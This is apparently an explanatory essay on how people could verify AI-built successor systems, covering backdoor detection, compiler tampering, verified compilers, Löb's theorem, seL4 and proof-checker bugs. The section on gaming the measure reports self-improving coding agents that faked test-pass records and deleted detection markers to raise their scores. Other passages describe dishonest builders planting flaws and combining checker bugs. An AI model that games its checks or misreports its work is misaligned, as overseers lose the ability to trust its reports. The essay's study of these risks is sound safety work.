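where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender predicts what the original function would have answered for a given input, and flags the input as a possible trigger if the actual answer is different. To make the prediction, it runs the function it received on random inputs and uses the results as examples. A known method that uses m − 1 examples predicts wrongly with a probability of at most the VC dimension divided by m, which is 1% for a VC dimension of 1 and 99 examples. If ε is one in 10,000, the chance that the attacker changed any of those examples is also at most about 1%. The defender will therefore detect a trigger at least 98% of the time.

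Using more examples improves the prediction but also raises the chance that one of them has been changed. Christiano and colleagues solve this by making the prediction several times, with fresh examples each time, and taking a majority vote. Changed examples may spoil one or two of the predictions but are unlikely to spoil most of them.

In practice computing power is limited, which favours the attacker. A class that is easy to learn from examples is also easy to defend. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can defend the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes almost any program people would want to run. So the bound on the defender's success doesn't apply to general software when computing power is limited.

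Decision trees, which sort inputs by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, are an encouraging exception. Christiano and colleagues show that if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect trees of reasonable size in the time it takes to run the tree once. Suppose the original tree asks every applicant six questions, and the attacker may change the decision for no more than one applicant in a million. If the altered tree reached its decision about the trigger after 13 questions, every applicant who shared the trigger's answers in both trees would get the changed decision. That would be at least one applicant in 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, which is over the attacker's limit. The altered tree therefore has to ask at least 14 questions about the trigger, and a defender who knows that most applicants get six could spot it by counting the questions.

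All these results depend on the random choice of trigger in step 2. Suppose every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that answers yes only to the trigger, and an f* that answers yes only to some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would almost always see a function that answers yes to one random input, along with an input to which that function answers no, so it couldn't tell f and f* apart.

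A dishonest builder has this advantage, since it can choose a trigger first and design the whole system around it. The game therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier would catch a flaw in a legible successor. But it does give a reason to prefer designs in which each answer is closely tied to many others, because a builder then can't change one answer without visibly changing the rest.

### Restricting and rebuilding the design

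A company could limit what its builder may write. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has such rules for programs in C. Every loop that is meant to end must have a maximum number of repetitions that an automatic tool can confirm. Functions may not call themselves, and a program may not request more memory after it starts up. If a program has three loops inside one another, each repeating at most 100 times, the innermost instructions run at most a million times, so a reviewer knows that the program won't run forever.

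These rules remove whole categories of mistakes, and a machine can check that the builder has obeyed them. But they wouldn't reveal a wrong number in a table. A program that obeys every rule can still contain a table of a million unrelated entries, which in the game gives an attacker a million places to make a change. Limiting the size of tables and the number of special cases would help more, but it would also exclude some useful knowledge, such as the rare drug reactions that a medical program needs to include.

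Another option is independent reimplementation, in which a second builder, preferably from a different developer, writes its own program from the same specification and the company compares the two programs' answers. Random tests would still be unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the company could run both programs permanently and stop for human review whenever they disagree. If only one program contains the flaw, they will disagree when somebody uses the trigger. This roughly doubles the cost of running the system, and it fails if both builders misread the specification in the same way or plant the same flaw. It also works badly for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a letter, because two programs without flaws would often disagree.

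The verifier can also ask for a simpler version of the design. There would be less to read, and a special case for a secret trigger would be easier to notice in 300 lines than in 30,000. Simplification can also remove a planted flaw by accident. Huang and colleagues got their three-line program by deleting whatever had little effect on the network's output, and a flaw with a rare trigger has almost no effect on ordinary outputs. But the company would have to run the simplified version instead of the original, which would still contain the flaw.

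Simplification can also delete rules that rarely apply but matter, such as the one that stops a patient from getting a drug they are allergic to. The verifier would need to examine every input on which the original and simplified versions differ or, where possible, obtain a proof that there are none. It should also have someone other than the builder do the simplifying.

### Why several reviews may not be enough

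Suppose three reviewers examine a design, each of them catches 70% of flaws, and they miss flaws independently of one another. A flaw gets past all three with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%. If the builder has planted ten flaws, the chance that the reviewers catch every one is 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%. So there is a 24% chance that at least one survives, and a dishonest builder may need only one. A catch rate of 70% is also higher than any in the Zurich experiments. Three reviewers who each had a 46% chance of finding the password in the error log would all miss it about 16% of the time.

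If the reviewers' errors were independent, the company could solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. Six reviewers would together miss 0.3⁶ of the flaws, or about 0.07%, and the chance that any of the ten survived would fall to 0.7%.

But reviewers often have the same blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues expect of AI reviewers in particular. Suppose one flaw in ten is of a kind that none of them would ever notice, and each reviewer catches about 78% of the others. Each still catches 70% overall, so a company that tested them one at a time would see no difference. Three reviewers together now miss

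0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11,

or 11% of flaws instead of 2.7%. The chance that at least one of ten flaws survives rises from 24% to 69%. More reviewers of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand of them would leave a 65% chance.

These figures assume that the flaws are spread randomly among the kinds that reviewers can and can't see. This is reasonable for accidents, but a builder that knew its reviewers well could plant all ten flaws where none of them would look. A few reviewers who work in very different ways may therefore be more useful than a larger group of similar ones. They could include a security engineer, an AI from another developer and an automatic tool that checks every number against its source.

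Shared blind spots also make it hard to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all flaws, there are about 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is left. This estimate is reasonable if the reviewers miss flaws independently, but flaws that neither could ever notice don't affect the calculation, so there could be fifty left instead of one.

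## Does a guarantee survive repeated self-rewriting?

A successor that can write software can also write its own replacement, and that replacement can write another. If people had to recheck every version from scratch, they would soon fall behind a system that produced a new one every day. They would need a guarantee that carries over from one version to the next.

### A flaw that clean source code doesn't show

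Programmers have faced this problem for decades with compilers, which turn source code into an *executable*, the machine instructions that a chip runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version can translate the source code of the next.

In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker can, in four steps, make a flaw survive this process without appearing in any source code.

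1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. Change it again so that whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Translate the altered source code and install the new compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will now find nothing wrong. If they rebuild the compiler from its clean source code, they have to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. Wheeler (2009) reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Thompson also altered the tool that displays machine instructions in readable form, so that it hid the extra ones. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the same danger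 in a security review of the Multics operating system, ten years before Thompson did.

People who read every line of a readable successor's source code still can't be certain of anything about the running program if the builder could have tampered with the compiler.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Compiling the source code with a second compiler and comparing the two executables doesn't help, because even two untampered compilers will almost never produce the same instructions. Many developers have a compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the result stops changing. This catches many accidental errors, but a compiler with Thompson's changes passes the check because it reproduces those changes every time.

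Wheeler's method, *diverse double-compiling*, combines the two ideas. Suppose people suspect a compiler executable, A. Its developers say they made it by using the compiler to compile its own source code, S. The people checking A also have an independent compiler, T, for the same language.

1. Use A to translate S. The result should be identical to A, bit for bit. If it isn't, the checkers haven't reproduced the original conditions and should find out why before they continue.
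2. Use T to translate S. Call the result B.
3. Use B to translate S. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will look nothing like A, because T chose its instructions. But if A is honest, A and B are translations of the same program, so they do the same thing, just as two different brands of calculator both give 4 for 2 + 2. When both translate S, they have to produce the same output, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, C will lack them, because neither T nor S had them to pass on. (If an older compiler made A, step 2 uses the older compiler's source code instead of S.)

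The method assumes that T, the computers and the comparison tool have no hidden changes that affect this particular test, although T can be slow or have unrelated bugs. T must also interpret the language as S requires, and the compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler that stamped the time on its output would fail the comparison for a harmless reason. Wheeler proved formally that, under his assumptions, a match means that A does what S specifies. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate corruption and GCC, which is large and widely used in industry.

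To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T, and people can repeat the test with several different compilers as T. Anyone worried about an AI builder could choose a compiler from before the builder existed.

A match doesn't mean that S is harmless. S could contain a planted flaw in plain view, so people still have to review it. The method also needs source code, and a successor's trained weights don't have any. The nearest equivalent would be the training program and its data, but reproducing a large training run bit for bit would be expensive and difficult.

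### A proof that covers every later generation

Wheeler's method checks one compiler at a time. Adam Chlipala, in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, describes how one proof could cover every later generation. Chlipala is a computer scientist who specialises in compilers that come with formal proofs. The proof shows that the compiler preserves behaviour, so for every program p and every input x,

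run(compile(p), x) = run(p, x).

For example, a compiler might replace 3 + 4 with 7 so the program doesn't have to do the addition. The proof would have to show that this never changes an answer.

A compiler is itself a program with an input and an output, so the equation also holds when p is the compiler. When the compiler translates its own source code, the result may be faster, but it does the same job, so it satisfies the same equation. Therefore, if generation n is correct, so is generation n + 1. The original proof covers generation 0, and by induction every later generation is correct, without anybody having to read it.

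Few projects have managed this. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, translates C, but its developers wrote it in the language of the Rocq proof assistant, so it can't translate itself. Chlipala's own project, Fiat Cryptography, translates part of Rocq's language, but nobody could write the whole compiler in that part.

CakeML, which compiles a language similar to Standard ML, is probably the best-known verified compiler that has compiled itself. Its developers ran it on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so the proof covers the resulting machine code as well as the source. This closes the gap that Thompson exploited. The proof assistant must still be trusted, however, and it runs on software built with a different compiler.

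The induction is easy partly because so little changes between generations. If the compiler is deterministic and its source code stays the same, generations 0 and 1 translate any program the same way, including that source code. Generation 2 is therefore identical to generation 1, and the improvement stops. To get further, someone has to write new source code and prove it correct, or the compiler has to make use of its extra speed, for example by searching for a better translation until it runs out of time.

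Chlipala proposes a challenge problem of the second kind, which is to build a compiler that can compile itself and uses large amounts of parallel computing to search among possible translations. It would come with proofs that its translations are correct and that it meets any other requirements that turn out to matter, such as not leaking secrets through its timing. Existing verified compilers search relatively little and rarely run in parallel. He expects search and parallelism to remain important in AI, where better compilers reduce the hardware companies need.

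A compiler that searches could return any of many correct programs, and an attacker might exploit that freedom. Chlipala suggests that people define a menu of acceptable behaviours, each fully determined in advance, and let the system pick one, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once".

Compilers are an unusually convenient case because a new version is correct if its output does what the source code specifies. An AI that improves its own judgement is supposed to make different decisions from the previous version, so a proof that its behaviour hadn't changed would rule out the improvement. Such an AI needs a guarantee that its new decisions are better, or at least stay within safe limits.

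### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), designed a program that provides such a guarantee in theory. Its original software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its environment. It also includes a utility function, a formula for what the machine is supposed to maximise. A *proof searcher* tries out pairs of a proof and a program that would rewrite the machine. It runs the program only if the proof establishes that

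expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search.

Before rewriting itself, the machine has to prove that it wouldn't do better by continuing to search for another rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore describes each rewrite as globally optimal.

Suppose a machine earns 1 point an hour and has 1,000 hours left. A rewrite would take 10 hours and raise its earnings to 1.2 points an hour, for a total of 990 × 1.2 = 1,188 points instead of 1,000. Beyond this arithmetic, the machine would have to prove from its axioms that the new code will earn 1.2 points an hour in its environment, and that no further search would beat it.

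In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, they say that even a change that seems sure to help, such as adding a testing tool to an AI that writes code, might confuse the AI, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

Even a working Gödel machine would guarantee only that its utility, as calculated from its axioms, goes up. If the axioms left out a second inlet to the water tank, every rewrite could come with a valid proof and still lead to a flood. The machine can also rewrite any part of itself, and *2006* (2007), an overview of AI research, points out that this includes destroying the proof searcher. Such a rewrite would be optimal by the machine's own measure, but people who relied on a proof of each change would get no more proofs.

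### Why a system can't vouch for its own proofs

A self-improving AI that relies on proofs has another problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, they considered a series of agents, each of which builds the next only if it can prove that doing so will achieve a given goal.

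Suppose the goal is safety, and agent 1 is considering building agent 2, which will make its own decisions using the same axioms. Agent 1 can't work out all those decisions in advance, or it wouldn't need agent 2. It could instead try to reason that agent 2 will act only after proving an action safe, that anything agent 2 proves is true, and that all of agent 2's actions will therefore be safe.

Agent 1 can't prove that anything agent 2 proves is true. Call the proof system that both agents use Σ, and write Prov(X) for "Σ has a proof of X". Agent 1 needs to prove Prov(X) → X, meaning "if Σ has a proof of X, then X is true", whenever X states that some action is safe. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that

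if Σ proves (Prov(X) → X), then Σ proves X.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that Löb's theorem applies to any system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. By this theorem, if agent 1 could prove in advance that all of agent 2's safety proofs are correct, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarises the theorem by saying that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

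The theorem's proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that Σ proves Prov(X) → X.

1. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then X is true". Σ can express sentences like this.
2. Suppose L has a proof. Σ can confirm that this proof exists, and combining that fact with L gives a proof of X. Σ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then X has a proof".
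3. By assumption, Σ also proves "if X has a proof, then X is true". Σ therefore proves "if L has a proof, then X is true".
4. That sentence is L, so Σ has proved L.
5. Σ can confirm that L has a proof, and by step 3 it proves X.

One way round the problem is to give each agent a stronger proof system than its successor. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, and each later system, T₁, T₂ and so on, adds an axiom saying that everything the previous system proves is true. An agent that uses T₅ can then trust a successor that uses T₄. But each rewrite weakens the proof system, and after five rewrites the newest agent uses T₀ and can't trust any successor in this way.

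Other proposals weaken one of the conditions of Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and offers two that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a system that estimates how likely a statement is, using arguments that later evidence can overturn. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a system, so it might be able to trust itself. However, its estimates may not satisfy a verifier who wants a proof.

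*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that it only helps the first agent find proofs. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### A checker that no version may change

People could apply this last idea by keeping the proof checker outside the AI and forbidding any version of the AI to change it. An article in ACM Queue proposes a similar design for today's AI agents. An agent would have to prove that each planned action was safe, much as proof-carrying code includes a proof with each program.

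A fixed checker avoids part of Löb's problem by separating the claim that agent 2 never acts without the checker's approval from the claim that whatever the checker approves is safe. Agent 1 can prove the first claim from agent 2's code, without assuming that agent 2's proofs are true. No agent has to prove the second, because people accept it after examining the checker, the axioms and the specification themselves. The guarantee can then last for any number of generations, as long as no version bypasses the checker.

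The AI could even be allowed to replace the checker with a faster one, if it proved that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject. Like the compiler's proof, this one would compare how two programs behave, not establish that their conclusions are true.

A serious limitation, though, is that the AI couldn't add axioms or change the specification. If the water company installed another inlet, the AI's axioms would be out of date, and people would have to correct them before relying on any new proof. If the AI discovered a better theory of how pumps fail, it couldn't use the theory to justify a plan until people had accepted it. The checker would also block safe actions that can't be proved safe from the existing axioms, or whose proofs are too long to find. The AI would have to wait for people more often as it learned more that its original axioms didn't cover.

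### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement for proof and tests each new version instead. It begins with one simple coding agent, made of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent rewrites only the Python code and the instructions in it.

In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent looks at its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts some coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The archive keeps versions that score worse than their parents, because a later improvement may build on them. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

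Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Most of the changes were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, making several attempts at a problem and picking the best, and keeping a record of earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first agent and the best one with other language models.

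| Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used during the 80 rounds | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress soon slowed in a comparison where the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the self-rewriting agents had become better at improving themselves.

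These gains are large, but they guarantee only performance on similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated rewriting could make the problem worse with each generation.

### Gaming the measure

The agents sometimes faked records of tests they had not run, including the message that all had passed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped develop the system, explains that the record then became part of the text the agent was working from. The agent later relied on it as evidence that its changes were correct.

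The researchers tried to have the system fix this fault. They made the program print special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. A language model inventing a tool's output tended to copy the markers into its own text, where a detection program could find them. Agents scored higher for fewer detections, up to a maximum of 2.

One agent scored 1.67 with real improvements. Another reached 2.0 after only two rounds of changes by deleting the code that printed the markers. The second agent still invented tool results, but the detection program could no longer detect them. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detection program from them. This kind of cheating was more common when the researchers didn't hide the program.

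The researchers caught the deletion because the system kept a readable record of every change. This gives some support to legible designs, since the score alone did not reveal the problem. But the change was short, the program was small, and the experiment was about this kind of fault.

Requiring proofs again wouldn't have prevented it. If a Gödel machine had used the same score as its utility function, deleting the markers would have increased its utility, and the machine might have found a valid proof of that.

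### The 2026 systems

Other researchers have built on the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from tests, so it doesn't inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) presents another system of self-improving coding agents.

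The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too, and tested them on tasks besides coding. One task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. The best agents' median score on it rose from 0 to 71%, although the first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format.

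The researchers then took the improvement procedures from agents that had worked on paper review and robotics, and used them to develop agents that grade olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best agents had a median score of 63%, compared with 0 for the original procedure. So the agents had learned something general about how to improve an agent, at least on these benchmarks.

In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, the agents could not change how they were scored or which agents the system picked as parents. The paper says this makes the experiments safer but limits how far the agents can modify themselves. A fixed proof checker involves much the same trade-off. The researchers would like future versions to change these parts as well, but they also warn that such systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

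### Did any of them become easier to read?

There is little evidence that the agents in either project made their code clearer, and they had no particular reason to. Both projects scored agents on how well they did their tasks, so an agent gained nothing from clearer code. A compiler that improves itself produces faster machine instructions. These may be harder to follow than the old ones, but with a proof of correctness, people don't have to read them. A Gödel machine would make its own code unreadable if that raised its utility.

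In the published code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, two agents each tried to improve the tool for editing files. One added 162 lines, including a rule that cancels an edit if the new file is less than 30% similar to the old one. The other added 30 lines and one new command, which replaces a piece of text if it appears exactly once in the file. The agent with the shorter change became the ancestor of many later agents. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and even the shorter change made the tool longer.

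The hyperagents began keeping notes in English about which versions had done best and why. For paper review, they replaced vague instructions, such as telling the model to be rigorous, with checklists and explicit decision rules. Someone inspecting the agents could learn more from these than from the original agent, which only asked the model for an answer. But there was also more to inspect, and the judgements still came from a language model whose internal workings nobody could read.

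Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could make itself more transparent if the score rewarded transparency. But as with circuit size in neural networks, an agent could game a simple measure such as code length, for instance by moving its logic into long instructions to the language model. A better test would be whether people can predict a new version's mistakes, although they could do this for only a small share of the versions.

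## How much checking remains after the rebuild?

People could study only a small share of the versions that a self-rewriting system produces, and even a successor that never changes takes work to check. The *verification burden* is the total work a verifier must do to be justified in relying on a system. A rebuild removes some of this work but also adds some, because a proof or a readable design gives people new things to check.

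The table compares three kinds of successor with the ordinary trained network they would replace.

| What needs checking | Program with a proof | Readable code without a proof | Sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Adds work, because people must read an exact statement of what they want | Adds less, because reviewers can use a looser description | Changes little |
| Match between world model and reality | Moves the work to a list of written assumptions | Moves the work to the code, where experts can question it | Changes little |
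| Code or weights | Removes most of the search for errors | Makes reading possible, but slow | Shrinks the work for circuits that people can isolate |
| Proof checker and other tools | Adds a little work | Adds a compiler and test programs | Adds tools for finding circuits |
| Hardware | Leaves the work, and adds more if the plan needs special chips | Leaves the work | Leaves the work |
| Learned parts left over | Shrinks the work if code can limit what they do | Shrinks it less, because only tests support the limits | Leaves the work, since the whole system is learned |
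| Changes after deployment | Adds repairs to the proof | Shrinks the work to the changed lines and whatever they affect | May require a new reading after retraining |

### A kernel with a proof

The best measurements for a proved program come from the seL4 operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the memory and processor for every other program on a computer, so one error in it can undermine all of them. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification says.

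| Part of the project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Program in C | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| Specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof, including libraries | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | About 20 person-years |

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It has 23 lines for each line of C, compared with the 3 to 10 that Tan gives for many published projects. A machine checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that other projects can reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel would take 6 person-years.

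As long as its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and handles every possible request as the specification describes. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another type of chip had uncovered 16 defects in it. The verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification.

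The proof cuts the reading time by less than half, from about 44 hours for the C code to about 25 for the specification, assuming a rate of 200 lines an hour. But the specification is easier to follow because it uses simpler concepts. When both are written in the same mathematical notation, it is a third as long as the C code.

People can also prove that a specification has a property that is shorter to state, and then read only that property. The seL4 team has done this for security, proving, for example, that one program can't change another's data without authorisation. Anyone who cares only about such properties can skip most of the specification's 4,900 lines.

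### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base is still fairly long. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes the following for granted.

- The assembly code, now about 340 lines on ARM chips, is correct.
- Another 1,200 lines of code start the kernel correctly.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's memory caches properly.
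- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.
- The axioms of the logic are consistent, and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly.

The compiler isn't on the list for some types of chip, because an automatic tool verifies its output there. (Elsewhere, people have to trust the compiler or check it separately, for instance with Wheeler's method.)

The seL4 developers argue that such a list is an advantage, because people can examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines. This does make the work more manageable, but some items are large. Many network cards, for example, copy incoming data straight into memory. A faulty card could overwrite the kernel, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes a computer without such a card. The developers therefore say that people must verify the driver (the program that controls the device) for every such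 device.

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only proved code. These would add to the work of checking hardware, because someone would have to verify the part of each chip that blocks unproved code, and then make sure that the chips in a data centre match the verified design.

### Who reads the specification?

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That seems right, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. To keep thieves out too, people would have to define what makes someone the rightful user.

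Some everyday concepts are much harder to define. A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 numbers, three for each pixel. A specification for a program that recognises dogs would have to state which combinations of those numbers show a dog, and nobody knows how to write that down. The closest anyone can come is to train a network on pictures of dogs and treat its answers as the definition. A proof would then show only that the successor agrees with a network that nobody can read.

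An AI could write the specification instead, but people would have to be able to check it. Suppose they want control software that never flies an aircraft into a building. One AI turns this requirement into 50,000 lines of formal definitions, and another writes the software and the proof. The proof checker protects people from mistakes or dishonesty by the second AI but not by the first, which might have defined "building" to exclude anything still under construction. People would have to read the definitions, which would take 250 hours at the rate above, or trust the AI that wrote them. If the definitions were as tangled as a network's weights, people might not understand them even after 250 hours.

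This problem is much smaller for requirements that apply to almost every program. For instance, a program should never read memory outside the area it has been given, or treat one kind of data as another. Experts could agree on a definition of these requirements once and then require proof that each of thousands of programs meets them, so each program would add almost nothing for people to read. These proofs prevent many security flaws, but they don't show whether a bank's lending rules are sensible.

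People can also test a specification by looking for bad programs that meet it. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The fix is to also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. An AI could search for such programs, and people wouldn't have to trust it, because they could see that an empty list is wrong. But if the AI found nothing, the specification could still have a gap that the AI had missed or chosen not to mention.

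This test would be worth running routinely, because Bursuc and colleagues found many faulty specifications even for the short, simple programs in the vericoding benchmark.

### How a correct program can leak secrets

A specification usually describes a program's answers but not how long they take, and people can learn things from the timing. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It accepts the right password and rejects every other, so it meets the obvious specification. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess when the first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the password one letter at a time, trying up to 26 letters in each position. That takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords.

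The program could prevent this by always comparing all eight letters. To get a proof that it leaks nothing, people would need a requirement such as *noninterference*. For any two situations s and t that differ only in their secrets, it requires that

what an outsider observes in s = what an outsider observes in t.

People still have to decide what the proof should assume an outsider can observe. If they include only the answers, the proof won't cover the delay. If they include the total time, it still may not cover the order in which the program uses memory, which another customer of the same cloud service might be able to detect. Each of these is a *side channel*, an indirect route by which information leaks, and a proof covers only the ones someone thought to include.

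The confidentiality proof for seL4 covers information stored inside the kernel, but it doesn't cover timing. Researchers have worked for years on a proof that does, and it was still unfinished in 2026. Sison (2026) explains that the new proof would apply only if the hardware provided suitable ways to prevent timing leaks, so part of the work would move to the chip.

A specification can also allow leaks by leaving choices open. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order, which lets the programmers use whichever order is fastest. The server could also base the order on what is in the boss's inbox. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode any six-digit number each time the employee opens the list.

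Chlipala's remedy is to choose from a menu of fixed behaviours, as he proposed for self-improving compilers. For the email server, the menu might include oldest first, newest first or alphabetical by sender, each with a rule for ties. The builder would choose one before the server held any private messages, and the server would then always use it. The choice can't reveal anything about messages that don't exist yet, and the builder can still pick the fastest of the three.

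This works well for short menus, because people can check each item. But nobody could list every acceptable answer a medical assistant could give. People would have to describe the menu with a general rule, which would be another specification that somebody had to get right.

### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson has probably made the strongest published criticism of formal verification for AI safety. He argues that a proof is about symbols and can't by itself guarantee anything about the physical world. Such a guarantee also requires an accurate model of the relevant part of the world, and he doubts that people can produce one for the harms they fear most.

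Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. A program could come with a proof that the machine never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. But proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of how it could affect the human body, and no such model is accurate enough.

Even a computer part can be hard to model. Programmers usually learn how a device behaves from the manufacturer's datasheet. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. A driver can therefore be proved to follow its datasheet and still fail on the real device. Murphy's group avoids this problem by deriving its specifications from the hardware design of an open-source chip. Manufacturers keep most designs secret, so few people could do the same. Those who could would still have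 to confirm that the chip matched its design.

A system can also fail even when each part works as proved. In a keynote abstract for the same summit, Anjana Rajan writes that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

Supporters have two good replies to Dickson. The first, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that every method relies on assumptions about the world, and people who build a world model at least have to write them down. The seL4 developers also say that testing can't avoid such assumptions.

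Early safety rules can also be much less ambitious. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already follow detailed written rules, and a machine could enforce a digital version of them. People wouldn't need a complete model of the human body to prove that a machine rejects any order without two approved signatures.

These replies make a good case for using proofs as one safeguard among several. They don't show that a proof could rule out harm in general, because existing rules cover only dangers that people have already thought of, and a very capable AI might find others. Here, a readable successor makes the assumptions easier to find, but people still have to check them.

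### False proofs that passed

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar appeared to have refuted the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The refutation was wrong, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that it passed both Lean and nanoda, an independent program that checks Lean proofs.

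Kumar found a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, and according to Lean (2026), a malicious program could use this to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a contradiction. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

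Nanoda had an unrelated bug instead, which its developer had fixed only days before. Kumar wrote a single false proof that exploited both bugs.

Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because, according to Lean (2026), it did not affect the recommended way of checking proofs that may be dishonest. Machine Logic notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used.

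Independent checkers protect very well against accidents, because two checkers with unrelated bugs will hardly ever accept the same false proof by chance. But a dishonest builder can look for a bug in each checker and combine the bugs, as Kumar did. The work this takes grows only in proportion to the number of checkers, so if finding one bug takes a month, deceiving three checkers takes about three months.

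A verifier can make this harder by using a checker that the builder has never seen. It can also keep every proof and recheck them all whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker. This takes little human effort, because machines do it. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that one independently written checker checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 37 minutes. A verifier can also try to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean*, a project to do this for Lean, has already found one bug.

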